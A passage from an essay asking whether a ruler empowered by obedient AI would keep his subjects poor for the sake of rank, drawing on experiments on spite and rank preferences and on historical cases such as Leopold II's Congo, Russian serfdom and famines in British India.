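People in this model can't do anything about their neighbours' cars, but a secure ruler can act on his subjects' wealth. If a subject builds a palace, he can restore his lead by building a taller one or knocking hers down. A ruler who cares less about each extra bit of lead the further ahead he gets, and who is already a billion times richer, would hardly notice the palace and probably wouldn't do either. The danger comes from a ruler who cares more about each extra bit as his lead grows.

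The economist Michael Keren thinks that very ambitious people value the step from second place to first more than the step from third to second (*Homo Economicus is also a social animal; ergo, he can be taxed*, 2025). A ruler who is already first has no further step to take, so he could be extremely ambitious in this sense without wanting a larger lead. For Keren, it matters whether mine is higher than yours, "not by how much". He concludes that a government could tax all billionaires heavily without making them feel any worse off, as long as the tax didn't change their order. Similarly, a ruler who cares only about rank could give away most of his wealth without feeling worse off, as long as he stayed first.

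Keren admits that he has found no direct evidence for this and that readers must rely on introspection. He cites a study of tournaments in which changing all the prizes didn't affect performance if the differences between them stayed the same. But people who cared about the gap in money would also behave this way. A 50% tax on everyone would halve those gaps, so the study doesn't show how billionaires would feel about it. Hopkins knows of perhaps one paper that tests rank directly against distance, and in it a mixture of the two fitted best.

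### Whom the ruler compares himself with

So far, every subject in the model owns the same amount, and the ruler compares himself with one of them. Real rulers could compare themselves with other people, and changing the reference group can matter as much as changing the measure.

A ruler might compare himself with the average. In *ERC* (Ockenfels and Bolton 2000), people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, which Hopkins describes as a comparison with the average of others. If the ruler divides his holdings by the average subject's, cutting the subjects' share from 1% to 0.01% improves his ratio a hundredfold, as before. But if he includes himself in the average, his ratio is *s*(*N* + 1), which is his share multiplied by a constant, and the same cut improves it by only 1%. His wealth can't exceed ten billion and one times an average that includes him, because his own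 wealth raises that average. A ruler who thought of himself as one human being among ten billion others might therefore be much less tempted to take more from them, even if he cared only about ratios.

The average also does not depend on how subjects divide the same total wealth. A ruler who compares himself with the average subject could let some subjects become enormously rich, as long as others had correspondingly less.

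A ruler who compares himself with his richest subject would mind inequality among his subjects very much. Suppose the richest subject owns a million times as much as the average subject. The ruler needs about 0.01% of everything to stay ahead of her. To be a million times richer than she is, he needs 99%, because he has to be a trillion times richer than the average subject. But if he took her fortune and divided wealth equally among his subjects, he would again need only 0.01% to be a million times richer than each of them. He could then give away almost everything.

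A ruler who wants nobody close to him in wealth has a reason to prevent large individual fortunes, but not to keep people poor in general. Most of his subjects would be better off if he made them equal than if he let a few of them get close to him. The losers would be people who were already rich or had a talent for getting rich.

The ruler might also not compare himself with his subjects. Keren quotes the novelist Anthony Trollope, who had no wish to be Sir Anthony but didn't know how he would feel if his friends Tom Hughes and Charles Reade became Sir Thomas and Sir Charles. Trollope presumably knew of many other knights whose titles had never troubled him, which suggests that he was comparing himself with his friends.

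If several rulers shared control, they would probably compare themselves with one another. Suppose ten rulers hold different amounts and each gives half their wealth to the subjects. Their order, their ratios to one another and their shares of the group's total stay the same, but the gaps between them halve. If they cared only about rank, share or ratio within the group, they could all be enormously generous without any of them losing standing.

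But a ruler who gave away half alone would fall behind the others, and might drop from first place to fourth. Each might therefore wait for the rest to go first, and all ten would keep everything, although none of them minded how rich the subjects were. Economists describe the same race among ordinary consumers, who compete over goods such as cars. The rulers could avoid it with a binding agreement to give away the same fraction, which would preserve their order, just as Keren's tax would among billionaires. They would need some way to check that nobody was hiding wealth, and wealth in another galaxy might be easy to hide.

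A single ruler has no such rivals, but he might compare himself with past rulers. If he measures himself against Genghis Khan, he will be ahead once he owns a solar system, however much his subjects acquire. Comparing himself with his own past could be riskier for them. A ruler who has always owned 99.99% might find a fall to 90% humiliating, even if he would not have minded 90% had he never owned more. His subjects would then do best if he became generous before he got used to owning nearly everything.

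Subjects compare too, of course, and whether a fixed share leaves them feeling richer depends partly on how much the ruler keeps. Suppose a subject's wellbeing is her own wealth minus *α* times Hopkins's average distance to people above her. She has only one person above her, the ruler, and he counts as one among ten billion, so that average distance is very nearly *sR*/*N*. Her wellbeing is then about

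(*R*/*N*) × [(1 − *s*) − *αs*],

which grows with the total only if *α* is less than (1 − *s*)/*s*. If the ruler keeps half, any *α* below 1 will do, and Hopkins assumes that *α* is below 1. If he keeps 99.99%, growth leaves her feeling worse off unless *α* is less than about 0.0001, even though she is getting richer all the time.

That calculation probably exaggerates how much she would mind. Hopkins assumes that people compare the consumption they can see, not everything others own. A subject may be far more bothered by the ruler's palace at the end of her road than by his billions of galaxies, and he could avoid upsetting her by building the palace somewhere else.

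## Experiments on whether people pay to keep others below them

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on ordinary people to find out how many of those who like being first also want a bigger lead. They usually let participants take less for themselves in exchange for a better position relative to somebody else.

People who are behind may accept such offers to drag a richer person down, while people who are ahead may accept them to keep others from catching up. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2024) note that people can also dislike being ahead, and that the strength of all these feelings varies a lot between people. A ruler has nobody above him, so evidence about envy of the rich applies more to his subjects than to him. The most useful evidence comes from people who are ahead of someone else or could be, and there is much less of it.

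### Vladimir's choice

In an Eastern European folk tale, God offers a poor peasant called Vladimir anything he likes, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes so that Ivan will lose both.

Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007), in *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, looked at how many people would do something similar for their own group. They gave a long questionnaire to 186 White students at the University of California, Los Angeles. At the end, the students imagined that the university was giving money to mostly White and mostly minority student organisations, and chose one of seven ways to divide it.

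| White organisations | Minority organisations | Students who chose this |
|---|---|---|
| $19 million | $25 million | 11.4% |
| $17 million | $21 million | 6.8% |
| $15 million | $17 million | 10.2% |
| $13 million | $13 million | 55.7% |
| $11 million | $9 million | 6.8% |
| $9 million | $5 million | 4.5% |
| $7 million | $1 million | 4.5% |

Each step down the table gives the White organisations $2 million less and the minority ones $4 million less. Fewer than 12% of the students chose the row that gave their own group the most money. Most chose equality, which Sidanius and colleagues attributed to a sense of fairness, though a student who simply didn't want the White organisations to fall behind would have chosen the same row.

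About 16% (28 students) put the White organisations ahead, giving up at least $8 million to do it. Someone who cares only about ordinal rank should choose $11 million against $9 million, because it is the cheapest way to come first, and 12 of the 28 did. The other 16, or 9% of everyone who answered, gave up another $2 million or $4 million to widen the lead. A ruler like the 12 could let his subjects become nearly as rich as he is, but one like the 16 would be much more dangerous because he would give up some of his own wealth to keep them further behind.

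Students were more likely to make Vladimir's choice if they saw the groups as rivals, agreeing with statements such as "Better jobs for African Americans means fewer good jobs for Whites". They were also more likely to make it if they scored high on social dominance orientation, a general preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. The correlations were modest, at 0.23 for rivalry and 0.31 for social dominance orientation. Each attitude still predicted the choice after Sidanius and colleagues controlled for the other, as well as for gender, economic conservatism and how strongly the students identified with their ethnic group. Strength of ethnic identity made no clear difference. All five factors together explained only about 14% of the differences between students.

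The students had nothing to gain or lose, and no organisation got any money. Making Vladimir's choice therefore required no sacrifice from them, but it also hurt nobody.

The link with social dominance orientation did not appear in Israel. *Prejudice and "Vladimir's Choice" Among Israeli Arabs and Jews* reports a study of 100 Jewish and 85 Arab Israelis. The researchers expected people who favoured hierarchy to make Vladimir's choice more often if they were Jewish, and so belonged to the higher-status group, and less often if they were Arab. In both groups, people who favoured hierarchy were more prejudiced, but only group membership correlated with Vladimir's choice. Because the two studies are small and point in different directions, we shouldn't rely much on a personality questionnaire to predict who would accept less to stay ahead.

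### What people who like hierarchy want

There is much better evidence that social dominance orientation affects how people treat those below them. Ho, Kteily and colleagues (2025), in *Social dominance orientation*, review three decades of research and conclude that it is the main motive behind inequality between groups. It is partly inherited and adapts to a person's circumstances, including how high their group stands. Dolan (2025), in *Social dominance orientation emerges in early childhood independent of parental socialization*, reports that children as young as five differ in it, and that those who like hierarchy seem to feel less empathy for low-status groups and to be less willing to correct unfair situations.

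Some people like hierarchy without wanting to hurt the people at the bottom. *The Nature of Social Dominance Orientation* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2015) separates two preferences that earlier questionnaires had mixed together. People high in *dominance* want the groups on top to keep the others down by force, and are more likely to support persecuting immigrants, for example. People high in *anti-egalitarianism* want some groups to have more than others, but are content for ordinary rules and beliefs to maintain the inequality. They tend to oppose welfare spending and affirmative action.

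The difference matters a great deal for a ruler's subjects. An anti-egalitarian ruler could keep 99.99% of everything, explain why he deserved it, and be satisfied even if the rest made everyone else enormously rich. A ruler who strongly agreed that "Some groups of people must be kept in their place", a statement from the dominance part of the questionnaire, would be more likely to want his subjects to be subordinate, and might take a subject's wealth as a sign that she had left her place.

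Both preferences concern groups, however. A small ruling circle might see itself as a group above all others, but a single ruler has no group to put on top. Nobody seems to know whether people who like hierarchy among groups also like a hierarchy with one person above everyone else.

### Richer or ahead?

Economists have mostly studied individuals. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds, one in which they had more than everyone else and one in which everybody had more but they had less than others. Many researchers have since copied the method. In one such question, people could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both worlds. One in three chose the $50,000, giving up half their possible income to be ahead.

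When the researchers made all the incomes four times as large, 48% chose to be ahead. This is consistent with people caring more about their position once they have enough to live on. If they do, a ruler with enough to live on for 10³³ years might care a lot about position. But this is only one comparison, and in another of Solnick and Hemenway's surveys, from 2005, people's incomes had no significant effect on how often they chose to be ahead.

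According to *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that gathers these results, people cared most about their rank in looks and intelligence, and among the least about their rank in health, safety and holidays. If rulers felt the same way, they would have little reason to object to a cure for cancer for their subjects, but more reason to object to their subjects becoming more intelligent.

The questions exaggerate how much people want to be above others, because someone who would prefer equality can avoid being behind only by choosing the world in which everyone else is poorer. In *Greed and Social Preferences* (Macko, 2025), 137 people made choices about 11 goods, with an equal division as a third option. Greedier people were more likely to choose the option that gave them the most in absolute terms or the largest lead over others. Greed and the desire for rank may therefore often go together, which would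 make it harder to find a ruler who wanted to be first but was happy to share.

*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that survey answers depend on the survey's design and on how much respondents know, and that people's actual decisions show that they care about real income. The surveys offer hypothetical incomes, which are easier to turn down than real money.

Even taken at face value, the answers mostly show that people dislike being behind. Each person chose between being first and being last, whereas a ruler chooses between being far ahead and being slightly less far ahead. The University of Vermont, where Solnick taught, summarized her later research as showing that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". A ruler who wanted that could let everyone else become almost as rich as he is.

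### Burning other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001) used real money in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* They put 116 people, most of them students, into groups of four and let them destroy one another's winnings. The players couldn't see or talk to each other. They first made money by betting over ten rounds. Two of the four also got extra money in every round and again at the end, and everyone knew they got it only because those two had the surnames that came first in the alphabet. After these gifts, the favoured players averaged about £11 and the others about £6.

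Each player could then destroy other people's money, at a price between 2p and 25p per pound destroyed. Nobody could gain money by doing this. Zizzo and Oswald had expected almost no one to pay 25p. In the main sessions, 62.5% of players destroyed some of other people's money, and the average player lost nearly half of what they had.

Most of this destruction came from envy of richer players, or from a sense that the favoured players didn't deserve their money. The richest players lost the most. The unfavoured players cared especially about the gifts, and destroyed almost a pound for every extra pound that another player had received by alphabetical luck. An all-powerful ruler has good reason to expect his subjects to feel the same way about him, but they can't destroy his wealth.

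The favoured players are more like a ruler, and they burned money too. Most of those who did burned at least as much of the other favoured player's money as of the two poorer players' money. About 15% burned more of the poorer players' money, which none of the poorer players did. Zizzo and Oswald suspect that many favoured players were retaliating in advance because they expected the others to burn their money. One wrote afterwards that he knew he was going to be "fried" by the other players, and so "I fried them first (1000 each!)".

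A secure ruler has no fear of attack, but that fear may not fully explain why people destroy others' money. In one version of the experiment in Zizzo's *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (2000), the computer picked one player at random and carried out only that player's decisions, so nobody could gain by retaliating in advance. The results were broadly similar. About 80% of the people who burned or redistributed money in his experiments took at least as much from the richer players as from the poorer ones. If that is typical, people who destroy wealth for its own sake usually target richer people rather than poorer ones.

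Raising the price of destroying other people's money from 2p to 25p had no effect on how many players did it, but it did affect how much they destroyed. Players destroyed about £5.60 on average when the price was 10p or lower, and about £3.15 when it was 25p. A low price may therefore not make many more people malicious, but it lets malicious people do more damage. This is relevant to a ruler who can destroy wealth at almost no cost.

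### Spite in Uttar Pradesh

Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade (2008), in *Spite and Development*, found much more spite than this among men in villages in Uttar Pradesh, a poor state in northern India. In one experiment, a man with 50 rupees, about a day's wage for an unskilled worker, could entrust it to a stranger from another village. If he did, the experimenters tripled the money, and the stranger could share it fairly or keep it all. A third man, who had 100 rupees, could then pay to punish the stranger. Each two-rupee coin he spent cost the stranger ten rupees.

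If the stranger shared, all three men had 100 rupees and nobody had done anything wrong. Yet between 61% and 73% of the 205 men in the third role punished him, depending on the castes of the players. Some gave reasons like "I want to defeat B [the stranger]" or "When somebody loses and goes home, it gives enjoyment". Each coin a man spent on punishment put him another eight rupees ahead of the stranger, who had had the same amount as him.

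It is hard to know how far to trust this. The third man had nothing to do in the experiment except punish or refrain, and people sometimes use a power because somebody has given it to them. But few participants can have misunderstood the task, since the experimenters excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. The remarks also sound sincere.

In a second set of experiments, which Fehr and colleagues took from work by Hoff and Pandey, villagers chose how much money they and an anonymous person of similar caste from the same village would get. Even the experimenters could not find out what any individual had chosen. In the table, the option that was worse for the other person comes first. Each pair of amounts gives the chooser's rupees, then the other person's.

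| Harsher option | Kinder option | High-caste people who chose the harsher one | Low-caste people who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 70 | 90 and 90 | 42% | 21% |
| 150 and 100 | 160 and 160 | 30% | 33% |
| 100 and 100 | 110 and 180 | 44% | 29% |
| 100 and 70 | 90 and 90 | 60% | 53% |
| 160 and 100 | 150 and 150 | 17% | 47% |
| 130 and 100 | 120 and 150 | 54% | 38% |
| 110 and 110 | 100 and 160 | 47% | 47% |

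The top row is the most relevant to a ruler with obedient AI, because making the other person poorer is free there. About a third of the people given that choice, counting both castes, took 20 rupees away from a neighbour to be ahead of him. In the second row, about a third gave up 10 rupees of their own to be ahead.

These numbers are uncertain, because most rows had only about 30 choosers of each caste. A person who would pay ten rupees for a lead, as in the second row, should also be willing to take a lead and ten extra rupees, as in the fifth. But only 17% of the high-caste choosers took the lead and the extra rupees, while 30% paid for a lead. Chance may explain this inconsistency.

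Across all the choices, Fehr and colleagues found that people of both castes wanted the other person to have more money when they themselves were ahead. When they were behind, high-caste people strongly disliked the other person's gains, and low-caste people did not. Since nobody chooses their caste, Fehr and colleagues suggest that high-caste villagers learned this dislike from a culture that insists on their superiority, though that culture does not seem to have made them meaner when they were ahead.

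High-caste pairs were also bad at cooperating. In a game in which both players did best if both cooperated, only 19% of high-caste pairs were cooperating after five rounds, compared with 67% of low-caste pairs. But Hoff, Kshetramade and Fehr (2009), in *Caste and Punishment*, found that low-caste people were much less willing than high-caste people to punish someone who had cheated a member of their own caste. If a long-lasting hierarchy makes people at the bottom less willing to stand up for each other, they may find it harder to resist a status-minded elite, however rich they are.

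### Paying when you are already ahead

A ruler is always ahead, but the chooser is not ahead under both options in any of the seven village choices. Fehr and colleagues describe a closer test by the psychologist Paul van Lange, who studied more than 2,000 people in the Netherlands and found that 12–13% were willing to pay to increase inequality. For example, they preferred getting 480 while someone else got 80 to getting 540 while the other person got 280. They were ahead either way, but gave up a ninth of their own money to widen the gap from 260 to 400.

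That figure is close to the 9% of Californian students who gave up money to widen an existing lead. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two experiments were very different and the 9% was only 16 of the 176 students who answered the question. Still, it seems reasonable to guess that about one person in ten would pay a noticeable amount to leave others further behind.

Another experiment suggests that such people want to improve their position relative to others. In a game where players could contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish each other, about 13% contributed nothing and punished those who had contributed. They did this only when each dollar they spent took more than a dollar from the victim. The spiteful punishment stopped completely when it took exactly one dollar, which would have left the gap between the two players unchanged.

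At that price, a punisher who is ahead keeps the same gap but slightly improves his ratio. If he has $30 and his victim has $20, and each loses a dollar, he goes from being 1.5 times as rich to about 1.53 times as rich. Someone who cared enough about ratios would have kept punishing, so these players may have cared about the gap instead. A ruler who cares about the gap is much less dangerous to people who already have little than one who cares about the ratio. The evidence about the players is weak, though, because the gain in ratio was small and cost a dollar.

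### Giving without losing one's place

Some experiments test instead whether people will let the poor become richer, and what stops them. In *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed people two strangers with unequal amounts of money and offered to move some from the richer one to the poorer one. The participants were more than 1,000 adults and children from India, China, the United States and a group of Tibetan herders, according to the news report *Let them be equal, but not too equal*. Adults were twice as likely to refuse if the transfer would make the poorer stranger the richer one. The herders disliked such reversals most, and children began to dislike them at six or seven, about two years after they began to dislike inequality.

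The participants mostly objected to changing the order, not to helping the person at the bottom, which is encouraging for people who think rank and shared wealth can coexist. A ruler who owns 99.99% of everything could make his subjects thousands of times richer without coming close to losing his top rank.

Later studies mostly support the finding. *Last Word Not Yet Spoken* reports both a general dislike of rank reversals and a special dislike of coming last. *Rank reversal aversion and fairness in hierarchies* proposes that people object to reversals only to the extent that they think the existing order is fair. A ruler who had seized power would presumably think his own place was fair, even if his subjects disagreed.

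Unlike the previous experiments, *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024) gave participants a rank of their own. The study recruited 55 people online and put each of them second in a group of three. Participants could accept or reject an offer to move points from one of the other two players to the other. The transfer never changed their own points but could change their rank.

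Participants rejected about 35% of the offers that would have dropped them to last place, compared with about 17% of those that left them second or moved them up. So people protected their rank even though it earned them no points. But they accepted most offers of both kinds, including about two thirds of those that put them last.

The participants fell into three types. The largest, with 28 people, disliked reversals of rank among the other players, but mainly when their own rank was safe. Another 15 cared most about their own rank and rejected about 75% of the offers that would have lowered it. The last 12 accepted almost every offer that made the result more equal. A ruler of any of the three types could let his subjects grow rich as long as he stayed on top, though a ruler of the second type would be the least likely to let anyone overtake him.

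In *Local inequality and own rank preferences*, Brown and Cason (2025) ran a larger experiment with 192 students at Purdue University. Each student was in a group of eight with earnings between $6 and $20, and could move money from one of the others to another. Students couldn't change their own earnings, but a large enough transfer between the right people could change their rank. About 90% of the choices moved some money. By far the most common choice was to take from the richest person and give to the poorest, which Brown and Cason call a "Robin Hood" transfer. When students could move themselves up in rank, they did so only about 12% of the time.

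That changed when the students first competed with one another. In some sessions, pairs of students with the same earnings played a game of pure chance for a dollar, and the winner ended up one place above the loser. Afterwards the students moved themselves up about 18% of the time. Mostly the losers did this, often by taking from the person who had just beaten them.

The winners' behaviour is more relevant to a ruler. The second-poorest student in a group could help the poorest by enough to be overtaken. Without the game, students did so in 48% of the cases where they could, compared with only 28% when they had just won their place from the poorest student. Winning a dollar by luck seems to have made them keener to stay ahead of the person they had beaten. Brown and Cason found no significant difference in how often students lowered their own rank overall, so the result may not hold up.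 If it does, a ruler who had fought his way to the top might guard his rank more closely than one who had inherited it, especially against the people he had defeated.

### From students to rulers

Rulers might differ from the people in these experiments in ways that make them kinder or crueller. The most obvious difference is that the experiments had low stakes. Zizzo and Oswald's players could cost a stranger a few pounds, the Indian villagers were dealing in a few days' wages at most, and nobody who lost went hungry. Some people who burn £5 for fun would be horrified to ruin a billion lives. On the other hand, the Dutch volunteers who widened their lead paid a ninth of their money to do it, whereas a ruler with obedient AI would barely notice the expense.

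Participants also knew that nobody would find out what they had done. A ruler's treatment of his subjects would be public, and he might want them or future historians to think well of him. But he might not care, since none of them could punish him.

The volunteers were also comparing themselves with other students or fellow villagers, whom they might easily see as rivals. People tend to care most about how they compare with those close to them. A ruler might not see his subjects as rivals at all, just as an adult doesn't compete with toddlers. That would protect them from his envy, but he might also feel less of the sympathy that kept most participants from taking advantage of one another.

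The most hopeful difference is that a ruler who can't lose faces no threat or competition, and that security might soften him. The Californian students who saw the groups as competitors were more likely to make Vladimir's choice, and the Purdue students fought over rank more after they had competed. According to *Social Dominance Orientation Boosts Collective Action Among Low-Status Groups*, social dominance orientation also tends to rise when people feel threatened or compete for resources and power. But the Californian students who liked hierarchy made Vladimir's choice more often whether or not they saw the groups as rivals, so security would probably not completely remove a ruler's desire to keep others below him.

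The people in these experiments were picked more or less at random from a university or a village, but rulers are not chosen that way. Suppose one person in ten would pay to leave others further behind, and such people are three times as likely as everyone else to become rulers. Then one ruler in four would be like this. If they were ten times as likely, more than half of rulers would be. We don't know the real figure, but people who enjoy being above others probably try harder to reach the top.

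People who seek power may not all want rank for its own sake. *Cheating at the Top* compares people with dominant personalities to people who merely have power, and finds that dominance explains dishonesty more consistently. It raises the possibility that dominant people seek power mainly because it gets them resources and frees them from other people's rules. A ruler with those motives would have what he wanted once he took power, and no particular reason to keep anyone poor. But a ruler who sought power because he enjoyed being above others would still need people below him.

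## Whether past rulers kept subjects poor for the sake of rank

For most of history, rulers stood far above their subjects, and most subjects were poor, but that doesn't show that the rulers wanted them poor. A king might leave his peasants with little because he wanted their grain, or because he feared what they would do with money and schooling. The best evidence that he cared about rank would be poverty that neither motive can explain.

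### The bandit who settles down

Greed explains much of how rulers have behaved, including why they have usually stopped short of taking everything. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asked why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer a warlord who robbed them every year to bandits who robbed them and left.

A bandit passing through has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. People in his path stop growing more than they need, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and drives the others away can come back every year, so he does better by taking only part of the harvest, which gives his victims a reason to work and save. He also gains by preventing murder, because people who are killed can't produce anything for him to tax, and by building things that raise output.

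Suppose villagers would grow 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxed them, and one sack less for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 20% brings the ruler 16 sacks, a tax of 50% brings him 25, and a tax of 80% brings him 16 again. A ruler who wants as much grain as possible takes half, which leaves the villagers 25 sacks. He also gets half of any extra grain, so he will build an irrigation ditch only if it adds at least two sacks for every sack he uses to build it, even though the villagers would gain from many ditches that add less.

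A ruler taxes his subjects' property instead of seizing it only while he expects to stay in power. If he may be gone in a year, he gains more by seizing a mill than by collecting one year's tax on it. He can promise not to seize it, but no judge can hold him to that promise. Olson says there has never been a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property.

Olson compares the settled ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison is grim for people whose ruler has obedient AI, because that ruler would have no use for his subjects.

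The grain example also suggests how to find evidence that a ruler wanted rank. A ruler who takes half the harvest may only want grain. If he takes 80%, he makes his subjects much poorer and himself poorer too, so unless he has made a mistake, he must want something besides grain, such as rank.

A ruler's pursuit of rank can also make subjects poor indirectly. Olson notes that a ruler can eat and wear only so much, and that even Versailles and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes cost little compared with rulers' pursuit of military power, international prestige and larger territories. Kings who wanted to outrank other kings taxed their own people as hard as they could to pay for these ambitions. They compared themselves with foreign rulers and took no pleasure in their peasants' poverty. A single ruler of the whole world would have no such rivals.

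### Why a frightened elite blocks growth

Fear of losing power can make a ruler turn down wealth. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) describes a ruler who takes a fixed fraction of what his citizens produce. He can allow changes, such as railways or better courts, that raise production at no cost to him. These would make him richer and his citizens less inclined to replace him, but they would also disrupt the arrangements that keep him in power. Merchants might become rich enough to challenge him, or workers might gather in cities where he has few soldiers. He would lose everything if he were replaced, so he may block the changes. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

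Let *α* be the factor by which the change multiplies output, *μ* the strength of the ruler's hold on power, and *γ* how many times stronger that hold is if he changes nothing. His chance of keeping power is ½ + *μ* if he allows the change. If he blocks it, his chance is

½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1),

where the last term reflects the citizens' wish for a ruler who would give them what they are missing. Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1. He allows the change if *α* times his chance of surviving it is at least as large as his chance of surviving without it.

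The table uses made-up numbers, in which the change would raise output by 10% (*α* = 1.1) and *γ* is 3.

| Hold on power | Chance of keeping power if he allows the change | Chance if he blocks it | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*μ* = 0) | 50% | 40% | Allows it |
| Moderate (*μ* = 0.2) | 70% | 100% | Blocks it |
| Very strong (*μ* = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | Allows it |

The weak ruler has to allow growth, because the citizens would be even more likely to throw him out if he didn't. The very strong ruler allows it because nobody can throw him out and he wants the extra 10%. Only the ruler in between, who is safe as long as nothing changes, blocks growth and gives up the extra money.

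A ruler with an invincible AI army would be stronger than any of these rulers, so he would have no reason to keep people poor out of fear. But the strong ruler in this model welcomes growth because he taxes it, so a ruler with an AI army might not share growth that came from his own machines.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some countries industrialised late, though they call their readings of history speculative. Emperor Francis I of Austria, who feared revolution, refused to let anyone build a steam railway. Britain's landowning aristocrats felt safe in the House of Lords and let industry grow, even though it lowered the value of their land and made mill owners rich. If they had needed everyone else to be poorer than themselves, they would surely have resisted much harder. But they kept their titles, so being overtaken in wealth may not have felt like losing rank.

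### One king, two countries

Slepnev's main example of what power does to people is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he supported public works to reduce unemployment and a law that stopped factories from employing children under 12. In the Congo, his agents and private companies forced people to collect rubber. When people brought too little, the agents and companies took hostages, burned villages and killed people. Soldiers cut off the hands of the dead, and sometimes of the living, to show their officers how many rebels they had killed.

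Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* compares places on either side of the rubber companies' old borders, which officials had drawn arbitrarily, and finds that people on the companies' side are still poorer, less healthy and less educated. Nobody knows how many people died. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate of 10 million, about half the population, but it covers 1880 to 1920, which includes years before and after Leopold's rule. Other modern estimates of the fall in population go as low as 1.2 million, according to *Atrocities in the Congo Free State*, and disease and famine account for part of the fall.

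Leopold II ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so his character can't explain the difference between his rule in the two places. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, attributes it to whose support he needed. A ruler who depends on many people can't pay each of them off, so he does better to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and schools, while a ruler who depends on a few can make them rich. In Belgium, Leopold had to work with elected governments, although at first only 137,000 people out of nearly six million could vote. In the Congo he needed only the armed men he paid.

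Racism might explain Leopold's treatment of the Congolese, but Bueno de Mesquita points out that Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, also relied on a small group of supporters when he ruled the Congo from 1965. Mobutu stole enormous sums and killed hundreds of thousands of people. His rule shows that a ruler can be terrible without racism, but racism may still have made a difference to Leopold, who might have found it harder to do the same to Europeans.

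Historians have also warned against overstating the king's role. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) describes a colonial state that was always short of money. Leopold funded it largely with his own money and wanted the Congolese to pay instead. Army columns carried too little food and plundered the villages they passed. Local officials decided for themselves how much food and labour to demand. The system for collecting rubber copied and intensified methods that slave and ivory traders already used in the east. Many people therefore had their own reasons to be violent, most of which involved extracting something from the Congolese.

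Leopold also cared about rank, but it was his rank among kings. Roes sees his colonialism as mainly a political project, and some of the money went on expeditions to the Nile and grand buildings at home. Leopold wanted his small country to have an empire like its neighbours'. He would have lost nothing if the Congolese had been rich, provided the rubber kept coming.

In 1908, under pressure from foreign critics and the Belgian parliament, Leopold handed the Congo over to the Belgian state. The transfer is a rough test of whether accountability helps, because the new rulers had to answer to voters, though none of those voters were Congolese. Bueno de Mesquita considers the change a significant improvement. Van Oost and Henriet, in *After Red Rubber*, report that people disagreed at the time about whether it was, and that the campaigner E. D. Morel saw "no change whatsoever".

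### Serfs who were richer than their neighbours

Russia under Tsar Nicholas I (1825–1855) is a clear case of a government that kept its country poor out of fear. Historians cited by Acemoglu and Robinson say that the state deliberately held industry back. Officials worried that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities, that railways would let those workers travel, and that schools would turn people against the monarchy. After Russia lost the Crimean War, the next tsar, Alexander II, decided that staying backward was more dangerous than change. He built railways and, in 1861, freed the serfs, peasants whom noble landowners could buy, sell and forbid to leave.

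The nobles had a simpler motive for keeping serfs, since they lived off the serfs' labour. Herd argues that most were selfish rather than sadistic, and that some of the worst abuses happened when a nobleman faced ruin and squeezed his serfs to save himself. He admits that he knows the period only from asking AI models about it. The historian Steven Hoch's study of the Petrovskoe estate supports part of his argument. The serfs there ate quite well by European standards of the time, but the managers flogged them constantly to keep them working and obedient.

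Russian nobles cared a great deal about rank and measured their wealth by how many "souls", or male serfs, they owned. But this didn't require the serfs to be poor. Some serfs of the Sheremetev family, one of the richest in Russia, made fortunes running textile works in the village of Ivanovo. A few even owned serfs themselves, in the count's name. These rich serfs still had to pay the count fees and could not leave without his permission, for which he could charge an enormous sum. A rich serf brought in more money than a poor one and didn't lower the count's rank.

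### Famine in India

Slepnev also says that famines, which killed many millions of people in India under British rule, stopped instantly when the British left in 1947. The contrast is real, but the change was less sudden. The worst famines came in the 1870s and 1890s. After that, railways and better relief rules made famine rare until 1943, when two to three million people died in Bengal. People have also died in severe droughts since independence, notably in Bihar in 1966–67 and Maharashtra in the early 1970s, but not on that scale.

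Stinginess and indifference explain the British record on famine in India better than a concern for rank does. When rice ran short in Bihar in 1873–74, the official Richard Temple imported enough to prevent mass deaths, and his superiors criticised him for wasting money. In the much larger famine that followed, the viceroy, Lord Lytton, sent Temple to Madras to keep spending down, and Temple set a tiny ration for people on relief work. Merchants went on exporting grain while people starved. During the Bengal famine of 1943, the British government put the war first and was slow to spare ships for food. Churchill also spoke of Indians with contempt, which makes it easier to let people die but doesn't imply wanting them to.

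The British cared about rank. In January 1877, as famine spread in the south, Lytton held a grand assembly in Delhi to proclaim Queen Victoria Empress of India. But the assembly would have been just as grand if nobody had been starving.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. Newspapers report that people are starving, and elections give the government a reason to care. China had neither a free press nor free elections when tens of millions died in the famine of 1959–61, after officials had reported enormous harvests that didn't exist.

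Democracy does less for people who go hungry year after year, because chronic hunger is seldom news. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it meant as many extra deaths every eight years or so as that whole famine in China. People who can vote are much safer from catastrophe, but a government that answers to them can still leave them very poor.

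### The rich citizens of the Gulf

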